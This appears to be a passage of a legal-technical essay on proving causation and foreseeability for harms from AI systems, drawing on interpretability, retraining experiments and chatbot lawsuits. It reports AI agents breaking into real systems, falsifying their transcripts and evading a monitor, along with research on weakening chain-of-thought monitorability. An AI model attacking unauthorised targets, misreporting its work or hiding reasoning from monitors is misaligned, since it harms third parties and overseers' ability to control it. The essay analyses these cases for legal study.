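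The experiment is close to a but-for test. If adding the hint changes the answer, the hint made the difference, even if the model's written reasoning doesn't mention it. A court can take the same approach. Suppose the program in the case of the misfiled blood test is a language model that advises the hospital to send the patient home, and its reasoning discusses only age and temperature. The expert can still rerun the program with the correct test, but one run is not enough because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the program recommends urgent care in 90 of 100 runs with the correct test, it would probably have done so for this patient, and the absence of the blood test from the original reasoning does not refute that.

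A stated reason can also be false. In its circuit-tracing research, Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the sum while another calculated its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer described the school method of carrying the 1. A model's explanation of a past output is a new output, and the training data contain many more accounts of how people add than of how networks do. Lawyers for hospitals, developers and claimants should be wary of relying on such an explanation.

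*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes what influenced a model's answer from what steps the model took to reach it, both of which people try to learn from written reasoning. Causation in court mostly concerns influence. A text could include every step of a correct calculation and still omit why the model started from one figure rather than another.

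Chen's models date from early 2025, and later ones are more capable, but this has not made their written reasoning more reliable as evidence. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that the usefulness of this text might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had difficulty shaping their written reasoning even on request. By November, Wang and colleagues were less optimistic in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The better a model predicts text after its initial training, the more it can work out without writing anything down, and some design changes have the same effect. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

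In December the UK government's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. A decision about one patient or one loan may need much less thought than that, so a model could make it without writing out the reasoning a claimant needs.

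*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI shows customers a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the original text. A claimant who has only this summary of the model's account may be missing details that mattered.

One recent investigation had to rely largely on written reasoning. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not run the main model involved. They therefore could not change one fact and run the model again, which is what makes the hint experiment convincing. They also found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

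### Hazards represented inside a network

Experiments inside a network can sometimes help a claimant without fully explaining the output. In the braking case, the developer might argue that the image was too dark for any system to find the pedestrian. An expert could train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect pedestrians from the activations in one of the network's middle layers. If the probe reliably detects pedestrians in other dark scenes, gives few false alarms, and detects this one, then the image contained a usable sign of a person, and that information reached the middle layer. This would undermine the developer's argument and suggest that the failure occurred in the later layers.

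A probe cannot show that the later layers used the information, since a network can carry information that has no effect on its output. The expert would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the score changed. If it did, the claimant would have good evidence of a mechanism at link 2, from the input and the model to the output.

This is not evidence that the developer knew about the pedestrian. The activations arose in a fraction of a second on the road, perhaps years after the developer chose the training images, and no employee was watching them. The same applies to a language model whose activations represent an illness that its written advice never mentions. Breach of duty depends on what a person did or failed to do, whereas a finding that the hazard was "in the network" describes the state of a machine.

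Patching also cannot compare network A with a carefully trained network. Restoring the outline component in network A raised the score to 0.57, so a stronger outline signal would have made the car brake. But that stronger signal came from a daylight run of the same network. A network trained on more night images would probably store its information in different units, so copying its activations into network A would usually produce meaningless results. An expert has to examine how training shaped the network to find out whether more night images would have strengthened the signal in the dark.

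## How can an output be traced to a choice the developer made?

The most direct way to find out whether a developer's choice mattered is to change it, rerun the accident scene through the system and see whether the car brakes. This experiment compares the careless version of the system with a careful one, as the but-for test requires. It is quick when the choice is a setting such as the braking threshold, but can be very expensive when the choice concerns the training data.

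### Changing the threshold

In the braking case, the pedestrian's score was 0.42. If the developer had set the threshold at 0.40 instead of 0.50, the car would have braked. Nobody needs to retrain the network to establish this, or even to run it again if the car recorded the score.

The claimant must also show that braking would have prevented the injury. A car travelling at speed $v$ needs a distance of

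$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop, where $t$ is the delay before the brakes act and $a$ is the deceleration. Take a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h the car covers about 4 m during the delay and 14 m while braking, which makes 18 m. The pedestrian was 25 m away, so the car would have stopped with 7 m to spare.

At 70 km/h the same car needs about 33 m to stop. With the lower threshold, it would still have braked, but it would have hit the pedestrian at about 38 km/h. The higher threshold would then not be a but-for cause of the collision, though it might have made the injuries worse.

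The 0.40 threshold also needs a justification, since the but-for test assumes only reasonable care. If a careful developer could have chosen 0.45, the car would still not have braked at that threshold, so the choice of 0.50 fails the but-for test. The result depends on whether the highest threshold a careful developer could have chosen is above or below 0.42, which no experiment on the car can determine.

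### Retraining the network

To test whether the shortage of night images caused the output, an expert has to train a new network. The expert adds the images a careful developer would have collected, keeps everything else the same, and then gives the new network the camera image from the accident.

The expert needs to train more than one new network because training is partly random. It usually starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order, so two networks trained on the same images can give the same scene different scores. Suppose the expert trains 20 networks in the original way and 20 with more night images. In the accident scene, 18 of the networks trained in the original way fail to brake (90%), compared with 3 of those trained with more night images (15%).

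Judea Pearl gave the name "probability of necessity" to the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both occurred. In its simplest form it is

$$PN = \frac{P(\text{failure with the omission}) - P(\text{failure with care})}{P(\text{failure with the omission})} = \frac{0.90-0.15}{0.90} \approx 83\%$$

Of 100 networks trained in the original way, 90 would fail, and 15 of those would have failed even with more night images. The other 75 would fail because of the omission. The network in the car is one of the 90 failures, so the chance that it is one of the 75 is 83%, which satisfies the balance of probabilities. If 12 of the 20 carefully trained networks had failed, the chance would be only 33%, and the claimant would lose on this evidence even though the omission had raised the failure rate from 60% to 90%.

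Jin Tian and Pearl showed that the formula assumes, first, that no hidden factor influences both the omission and the failure. An expert can satisfy this assumption by deciding which networks get the extra images, as long as the 20 original-style networks reproduce the developer's process. The formula also assumes that more night images never turn a network that would have braked into one that would not. This is less certain, since a network might improve in the dark but get worse near vans.

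Without that second assumption, the formula gives only the lowest possible value. The highest is 94% in the example with 3 failures and 44% in the example with 12, so both results stay on the same side of one half. The small number of networks is a bigger concern. For the example with 3 failures, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 94%, so the claimant may clear one half by much less than the 83% estimate suggests.

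The probability of necessity exceeds one half when the omission more than doubles the failure rate. Lawyers know this argument from cases about toxic substances. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), a US federal appeals court required evidence that a morning sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), several judges of the UK Supreme Court were wary of deciding one person's case on such statistics alone, because a rate in a population does not show what happened to any one member.

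That objection applies less to retraining, because all 40 networks process the scene in which the claimant was injured, whereas a drug study compares people who differ in many ways. But we still don't know how chance would have affected the developer's own training run if the images had been different. Reusing the developer's starting weights would remove only part of this uncertainty, because the new images would change every later step.

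### Estimating the result without retraining

Few claimants could pay to train 40 large networks. Computer scientists have developed cheaper methods that try to predict what retraining would show.

Influence functions estimate how an output would change if one example had been missing from the training data:

$$f(x;\theta_{-z})-f(x;\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(x;\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\theta)$$

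Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the output for the accident scene with the actual weights $\theta$, $\theta_{-z}$ are the weights without example $z$, and $n$ is the number of examples. The gradient of $L$ measures how $z$ pulled on the weights. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training error, which determines how far the weights would move without $z$. The gradient of $f$ converts that movement into a change in the output.

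The formula works best if training has settled at a single best set of weights, which usually doesn't happen with neural networks. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) described the resulting trade-off between methods that needed little computation but could struggle with neural networks and accurate methods that required thousands of trained models. In tests on image classifiers and language models, their method matched the accurate ones with only a handful of models.

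Most such methods trace an output to examples in the training data, but the claimant's complaint is that night images were missing from it. An expert can estimate the effect of adding an image by reversing the sign in the influence formula, but somebody must first collect the missing images. The estimate also assumes a small change to the training data, whereas a careful developer might have added many thousands of images.

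Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, addressed a question closer to the legal one. A modern model often goes through several stages of training, and they estimated how its behaviour would differ if one stage had not happened. Their method has four steps:

1. Record how far each update in the stage moved the weights.
2. Estimate how every later update would have enlarged, shrunk or redirected that movement.
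3. Convert the remaining movement into a change in the output for a particular input.
4. Add up the changes for all the updates in the stage.

The calculation includes both the data and training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. It requires gradients and other records saved during training, so a developer who did not save them would have to repeat the run.

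Zhang and colleagues checked the estimates by actually retraining models with a stage left out. On handwritten digits, the correlation between estimated and real effects averaged 0.95, where 1 is perfect. On harder tasks it varied:

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

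Their mathematics implies that early stages are the hardest to assess, because the limit on the error grows exponentially with the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training. The results for photographs and comments fit this pattern, but those for X-rays do not. This weakness matters in the braking case if the developer should have included the night images from the start.

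A high correlation also does not guarantee a correct answer to the but-for question. A method that always reported half the true effect would have a perfect correlation. If a change in training would have raised the pedestrian's score from 0.42 to 0.52, that method would predict 0.47, and the expert would wrongly conclude that the car would not have braked.

The method also differs from the legal test because it compares the model with one that skipped a training stage, whereas a careful developer would have carried out that stage with better images. Skipping a stage could still help an expert narrow the search. Zhang and colleagues divided the training of the hair-colour model into ten stages and looked for those that had taught it to associate blonde hair with gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages weakened the association, and leaving out the lowest-scoring one strengthened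 it. But when they scattered deliberately corrupted images evenly through another model's training, the method had more trouble finding the affected batches. A shortage of night images also affects the whole run, so there may be no particular stage to find.

Tracing behaviour to its source is also difficult in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at a task. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a small language model and tested whether attribution methods could find its known source. A simple control ranked the training steps by the size of their gradients, without any information about the behaviour. It did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. An expert who reported only that a method did four times better than chance would therefore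 show very little. After Nautiyal controlled for the model's fluency, the results for individual attempts varied so much between runs that a single run could not show whether the methods worked.

These estimates are useful for deciding which retraining experiment to pay for. Given their measured accuracy so far, a court should hesitate to accept an estimate in place of the experiment when the predicted score is anywhere near the threshold.

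### Replaying the incidents of 2026

Investigators used replay and retraining after several AI models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents. The company had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's researchers edited the model's input at chosen points in the records and reran the model from there many times.

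In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name closely resembled that of the fictional target. The model took some action against the company in about 69% of unedited replays. Adding evidence that the company was a long-established business made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the model's instructions reduced it to zero.

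The original instructions had not specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. People made that choice, and the replays are evidence of its effect. The formula above gives a 100% probability that the missing prohibition was necessary for the attack, and a 67% probability that a missing notice was. Both figures apply only from the point where the replays began, when the model had already found the company.

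Anthropic replayed one decision point for Claude Mythos 5 with added signs that the surroundings were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. When told outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model did not continue by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had processed, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

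A claimant could not assume that a warning somewhere in the instructions would have prevented the harm. An expert would have to test the warning with the wording and position that a careful operator would have used.

Anthropic also evaluated safeguards that had been switched off or had not been part of the tests. Its filters for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents it examined in depth. A separate monitor, which reviews activity afterwards, would probably have missed the incident involving Mythos 5. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when the researchers hid the model's written reasoning, which had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

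UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in July during a test that the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 times on several models, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The harm was therefore unlikely in any one run, but this does not rule out proving causation. If a safeguard would have cut the 21% rate by more than half, omitting it more than doubled the risk, which would pass the test of doubled risk.

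In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the institute's test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Correcting the model's stated view of its surroundings would therefore not reliably have prevented an attack.

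Replays of this kind are less exact than a replay of the braking case. The car's network needs only the recorded image, but an AI agent acts, receives a response and acts again, so the investigators have to invent responses for every new path. A model in a replay may also conclude that its surroundings are simulated, which is true in the replay but was false in the original incident. A replay that begins late in the record also includes the model's earlier actions, which may encourage it to continue.

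None of these replays changed how Anthropic had trained the model, so they do not trace outputs to the developer's earlier choices. Anthropic investigated those choices separately. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. In Anthropic's tests, the version trained without these tasks behaved slightly worse, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it.

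After the incidents, Anthropic's researchers resumed training from a copy of the model saved midway through, using a larger set of these tasks. They then scored how far the resulting model explained away inconvenient evidence, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. It averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, but it found no single root cause.

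This is close to the experiment a claimant would want, but the retrained model used a larger set of tasks than Anthropic had when it made the original choice. A court would compare the released model with what a careful developer could have done at that time. The score is also an average over 12 invented scenarios, so it doesn't measure how often the model would have caused the actual incident. Replaying the incident with the rejected version would be more direct, but still imperfect, because the two versions also differed in how training penalised unnecessary questions.

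An event can have many but-for causes, so the absence of a single root cause matters less in law than it might seem. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. If so, the misconfiguration was a but-for cause, and showing this does not require explaining the model's behaviour. The model's training may have been another.

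### Several contributors to one model

An outside partner had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, which is an example of the dispersed causation that Kim describes.

Suppose that in the braking case a supplier trained a general image network, and the carmaker then trained it further on road scenes. Both carelessly used too few night images. An expert trains 20 networks for each combination of care and carelessness:

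| Who takes care? | Networks that fail to brake | Probability that this care would have prevented the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18 of 20 | |
| Supplier only | 11 of 20 | 39% |
| Carmaker only | 12 of 20 | 33% |
| Both | 3 of 20 | 83% |

The claimant can show that the two firms' carelessness together probably changed the outcome, but not that either firm's carelessness did. The claim therefore fails against both firms under the ordinary but-for test.

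The 15 networks that care by both firms would have saved present two different problems. Care by one firm alone could have saved at most 13 of them, seven through the supplier and six through the carmaker. In those networks one firm's carelessness was a but-for cause, but nobody can tell whether the network in the car was one of the supplier's seven or the carmaker's six. This resembles *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards the claimant and only one of them hit his eye. The Supreme Court of California held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. In the other networks, at least two of the 15, either firm's carelessness was enough to stop the car from braking, as with the two firms that supplied images for network B. Because the evidence cannot show which line of reasoning applies, a claimant would need a court to accept both.

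The order of training can make this worse. The carmaker's later training might erase what the network had learned from the supplier's night images, in which case better images would have made no difference. An expert who tested the network only as it was before the carmaker's training would not discover this.

### When nobody can run the experiment

Retraining a model cannot show the effect of some breaches, such as a careless failure to test the model before release. Testing does not alter a model by itself, so the claimant has to show what people would have done with the results. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives this as a reason to prefer strict liability, since a claimant who proves that the developer should have tested more must also prove that it would then have withheld the model or added safeguards. For example, Anthropic released one of two versions of Mythos 5 although a test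 result slightly favoured the other, so a claimant would need to show that better tests would have given a much stronger warning.

Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that American courts have often relaxed the proof required. For example, when a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the injured person would have followed a warning, which is hard to prove.

A more general version comes from *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). A woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital negligently prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor whom nobody had seen for more than five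 hours. No one could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court allowed full damages.

According to Ramakrishnan, judges tend to be most generous to claimants when the evidence of carelessness is strong, partly because juries usually decide breach and causation in a single verdict. Courts have gone further where the ordinary rules would defeat a whole category of claimants. In litigation over DES, a drug given to pregnant women, they allowed claims against manufacturers in proportion to their market share, and in asbestos cases they substantially rewrote the requirements for proof.

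Calabresi's reasoning would help the claimant considerably in the braking case. Using too few night images is careless because it makes a network more likely to miss pedestrians in the dark, and this network missed a pedestrian in the dark. A jury could infer causation from that without seeing a retrained network. But the jury would not have to draw that inference, and most of these decisions only help a claimant get the case to a jury. English courts have allowed narrower exceptions.

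A relaxed rule also gives the developer, rather than the claimant, the most reason to run the experiment. If the jury may infer causation from the carelessness, a developer that can show 12 of 20 carefully trained networks failing in the same scene has a good answer, because the probability that its omission mattered is then only about a third. The developer usually has the training data, original settings and computers needed for the experiment. It can also withhold an unfavourable result unless the claimant has a way to obtain it.

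## Do explanations show that the harm was foreseeable?

Suppose retrained networks show that the car in the braking case would have braked if the developer had used more night images. The claimant must still prove proximate cause, which requires that the harm was of a foreseeable kind and arose from the risk that made the developer's conduct wrongful. Courts judge foreseeability as of the time of the conduct, but an expert explains the output after the harm, so even a correct explanation may not be evidence of what the developer could have known.

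### The kind of harm and the risk behind it

Harm can be legally foreseeable even if the exact way it happens is not. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case that English courts follow, workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that severely burned him. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

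In one of the third Restatement's illustrations of the rule about risk, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a nine-year-old, who drops it and breaks her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might have shot someone, not because the gun was heavy, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

An explanation can help a court apply this rule, because it can identify which risk led to the harm. Suppose the car hits a pedestrian in daylight, beside a van with diagonal stripes, and an expert finds that the stripes made the network miss the pedestrian. More night images would have prevented this, but only because the photographers would have taken them on streets full of striped delivery vans. The shortage of night images passes the but-for test, so the question is whether the harm came from the risk that made the shortage careless. The reason to collect night images is the danger of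 missing people in the dark, and this accident happened in daylight, so the developer could compare the collision to the broken toe. The claimant could reply that the real risk was missing pedestrians in any scene that the training images covered poorly. The court has to decide how broadly to describe the risk, because the expert's finding about the stripes doesn't settle that.

### Explanations that come too late

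In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients became paralysed after receiving spinal anaesthetics in 1947. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules in disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Experts could explain this by the time of the trial, but nobody had known of the danger in 1947, so the claims failed. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles".

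An explanation can even help the defendant. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked an asbestos cement cover into a bath of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man nearby. Later experiments showed that the heat had changed the cement and released water. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable, because the burns came from a reaction nobody had known about rather than from a splash, which was foreseeable.

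The same could happen to a claimant whose expert finds a strange and subtle reason for a network's output. The finding would strengthen the proof of link 2, from the input and the model to the output, but the stranger the reason, the easier it is for the developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

### Bathaee's argument that the tests fail

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argued that opacity can defeat the legal tests altogether. The argument about foreseeability has five steps:

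1. Tests of intent and causation rely on evidence of human behaviour, such as what a person foresaw, planned or believed. Courts find it in testimony, emails and common knowledge of how people act.
2. A system that learns from data may use patterns that no human can perceive, and it cannot communicate its reasons.
3. Its creator therefore may not be able to foresee what it will do, and nobody may be able to inspect its reasoning afterwards.
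4. If even the creator cannot foresee the effects, a reasonable person cannot either.
5. The claimant therefore cannot prove that the harm was foreseeable, and proximate cause becomes an arbitrary limit on liability.

Bathaee pointed to trading algorithms, which had already caused sudden market crashes that were hard to predict.

A related argument concerns legal tests that require a connection between the wrong and the harm. Suppose an investor's AI buys shares in a company that has lied about a research project. To sue for fraud, the investor has to prove reliance on the lie, but the AI may have given the lie no weight. Bathaee distinguished strong black boxes, which nobody can analyse, from weak ones, for which an expert can roughly rank the inputs by importance. Even with a weak black box, the investor would probably need a saved copy of the AI for an expert to test.

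The third step combines two claims that need separate answers. Inspecting an AI after the event has become easier than Bathaee expected. If the investor kept the AI and its inputs, an expert can replace the lie with the truth and see whether the AI still buys the shares, as with the mistyped salary in the loan example. The expert doesn't need to explain the AI's reasoning to do this.

Foreseeing harm does not depend on inspection either. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, quotes Judge Richard Posner's remark that a zoo that lets a tiger escape cannot avoid liability by blaming the tiger. Nobody can inspect a tiger's reasoning or predict whom it will attack, but zoos cage tigers because of the danger of an attack. Bathaee's fourth step similarly fails because a developer who cannot predict a network's individual outputs may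 still be able to predict the kind of harm that bad ones will cause.

Bathaee proposed a sliding scale that would make liability easier to establish when an AI system is more autonomous and less transparent. Legislators might want such a rule for other reasons, but the braking case can meet the foreseeability test without it.

### How generally to describe the harm

Lior (2024) defends the existing doctrine in *Holding AI Accountable*. Under that doctrine, a jury can find that harm was foreseeable if it came from a general type of risk that a reasonable person would have tried to reduce, even if the specific way it happened was not foreseeable.

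In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site. The car hit a worker and threw him into a container of boiling-hot liquid. New York's highest court held that the contractor could be liable even if it had not anticipated exactly how the accident would happen, and left foreseeability to the jury.

Lior divides AI risks into misuse, failures of capability (such as missing a pedestrian) and failures of alignment, in which a system pursues goals other than those people gave it. In Lior's view, the first two seldom make foreseeability difficult to decide. Experts warn about alignment failures in general, but the specific failure is extremely hard to foresee. Whether the harm counts as foreseeable then depends on how generally the court describes it.

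The braking case has the same difficulty if the van's paint turns out to matter:

| Description of the harm | Could the developer have foreseen it before release? |
|---|---|
| An AI system injures someone | Yes |
| A car fails to brake for a pedestrian at night | Yes |
| A car fails to brake for a pedestrian beside a parked van at night | Probably |
| A car fails to brake because one van's stripes hide a pedestrian's outline from the network | Probably not, until someone discovers the effect |

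Bathaee's conclusion follows only if the court uses the last description. Under the first, almost any injury from AI would be foreseeable, and the test would no longer limit liability. The second fits the claim best, because the danger of missing pedestrians at night is what makes it careless to use too few night images. If that carelessness contributed to the failure, the stripes' role should not defeat the claim, just as the explosion did not defeat the claim in *Hughes*.

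If the developer had trained the network well for night driving and only the stripes made it fail, the claimant would have the more basic problem of identifying anything the developer did wrong.

Lior favours describing alignment failures broadly. He argues that AI companies know the problem is inherent in the technology and still release their products, and that a narrow description would let them use the problem to escape liability. This is a reasonable argument about fairness and deterrence, but it could go too far. Lior also suggests that catastrophic risks from AI are foreseeable because writers have imagined a machine that destroys the world to make paperclips. If a prediction that broad were enough, nearly every harm would be foreseeable. The third Restatement leaves the choice of description to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts, and experiments on a network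 cannot show which one to use.

### When an explanation makes the next harm foreseeable

A discovery made too late to help one claimant may still help later claimants show that the harm was foreseeable. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian beside a striped van in January, an expert publishes the explanation in March, and another car with the same network has the same kind of accident in June. The developer can no longer argue that the effect of the stripes was unforeseeable. Denning made the same point in *Roe* when he said that by 1954 it would have been negligent not to realise the danger.

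The second claim, however, would rely on the developer's failure to act between March and June, because the March publication cannot make the original choice of training images careless. To meet the but-for test, the second claimant would have to prove that a careful developer could have corrected the network, or stopped the cars from using it, before the accident.

A developer can also learn of a danger before anyone has explained it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints against OpenAI from state attorneys general and five from private claimants. These are only allegations, but they make it harder for OpenAI to say in a later case that it had never heard of the danger.

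Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, a paper from March, argue that some fabricated output is foreseeable because it follows calculably from a model's architecture and input. Their main example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. To explain how this could happen, they reduce a language model to a single attention head, a component that determines how much weight each earlier piece of text receives. They give each type of text a vector (leaving out a third coordinate that is always zero):

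- neutral facts, $A=(0.4,-0.3)$;
- correct law, $B=(0.8,0)$;
- an unsettled legal question, $C=(-0.2,-0.2)$;
- fabricated law, $D=(0.9,0.5)$.

At each step, the model calculates a weighted average $N=(x,y)$ of all the text so far and produces the type whose vector has the largest dot product with $N$. From the prompt ACCA, it produces two pieces of neutral fact, six of correct law, and then a fabrication. Fabricated law overtakes correct law when

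$$D\cdot N>B\cdot N\iff 0.9x+0.5y>0.8x\iff x>-5y$$

Here $y$ is negative. Each piece of correct law the model produces makes $x$ larger relative to the size of $y$, so a run of good output brings the model closer to the point where it fabricates. Restrepo and colleagues warn that this also leads a lawyer to trust the model just before it fails.

The calculation is sound, but it is weak evidence about real models because the researchers chose the vectors for illustration and describe the model as an intentional simplification. They identify the unsettled question as the main source of instability. But with their own numbers, replacing both pieces of that question with neutral facts makes the fabrication come sooner, after four pieces of correct law instead of six.

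An output can also be calculable without being foreseeable. Anyone with the car's network and the accident image could calculate the score of 0.42, but before the accident nobody had that image. Conversely, a random failure is foreseeable if people know that it happens. A company that knows one in a thousand of its tyres will burst can foresee that one will burst without knowing which.

Fabricated citations are already foreseeable because courts around the world have dealt with many of them. Restrepo and colleagues accept that courts do not need their theory to penalise lawyers for unverified citations. A reliable method for predicting which prompts lead to fabrication could still make a more specific failure foreseeable.

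### When a person acts on the output

In the braking case, link 3, from output to action, is a fixed rule. In lawsuits over chatbots, it is a person's decision, and link 4 may be suicide or an attack on others. The defendant can then raise two separate arguments:

- The person would have done the same thing without the chatbot's output, so the output fails the but-for test.
- The person's decision was an intervening act that broke the chain of causation, even if the output influenced it.

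American courts used to be receptive to the second argument. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a railway negligently spilled gasoline into a street, and a man lit it with a match. The court held that the railway could be liable if he had been careless, for example in lighting a cigar, but not if he had started the fire on purpose. According to *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, most courts now ask only whether the intervening act was foreseeable, although some still give extra weight to crimes. Juries can also divide fault between the parties, so another person's wrongdoing may reduce a developer's share of the damages without removing its liability.

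A deliberate act does not break the chain of causation if the defendant had a duty to guard against that act. Posner gives the example of a hospital that fails to watch a patient it knows to be suicidal. The House of Lords applied this principle in *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), after a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in his cell. The Lords held the police liable but halved the damages because the prisoner shared responsibility for his death.

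*Raine v. OpenAI* partly concerns whether an AI company has a comparable duty to its users. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over months of conversations and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had misused the product in an unforeseeable way.

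The San Francisco court is now coordinating a group of suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents claimants, announced three more suits, which it expects will join the group. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. According to the announcement, he had no history of mental health problems, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This evidence about link 3 comes from his life rather than from the network.

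An expert in such a case could rerun a conversation many times with a safeguard added. Suppose that in 95% of the runs the chatbot stops discussing suicide and directs the user to help. That is good evidence about link 2, but nobody can rerun the person. If the court finds a 40% chance that the user would have survived after receiving the safer response, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented the death is

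$$0.95\times0.40=38\%$$

This does not meet the balance of probabilities. Even if the safeguard worked in every run, the figure would rise only to 40%. To exceed 50%, the claimant needs better evidence about the user, such as messages, medical records and testimony from people who knew them. A claimant who succeeds on that point still has to answer the argument about an intervening act.

In the suits over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, someone other than the victim made the choice. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, the suit alleges that the student accused of the attack asked ChatGPT about the busiest times at the student union, and that OpenAI should have designed the product to alert someone when police might need to investigate. The student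 has pleaded not guilty to murder. A survivor, Reese Gourley, is also suing OpenAI, as Cross (2026) reports in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of the suits over the shooting. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, a widow argued that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Neither argument depends on how ChatGPT produced its answers.

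Claimants may have better evidence of foreseeability in the suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. One suit alleges that OpenAI failed to report the shooter to the authorities after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that thirty people who were present at the shooting filed further suits in September. If the allegation about the flag is true, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that violence was unforeseeable, whatever was happening inside the network. The claimants would still have to prove that a report to the police would probably have prevented the shooting.

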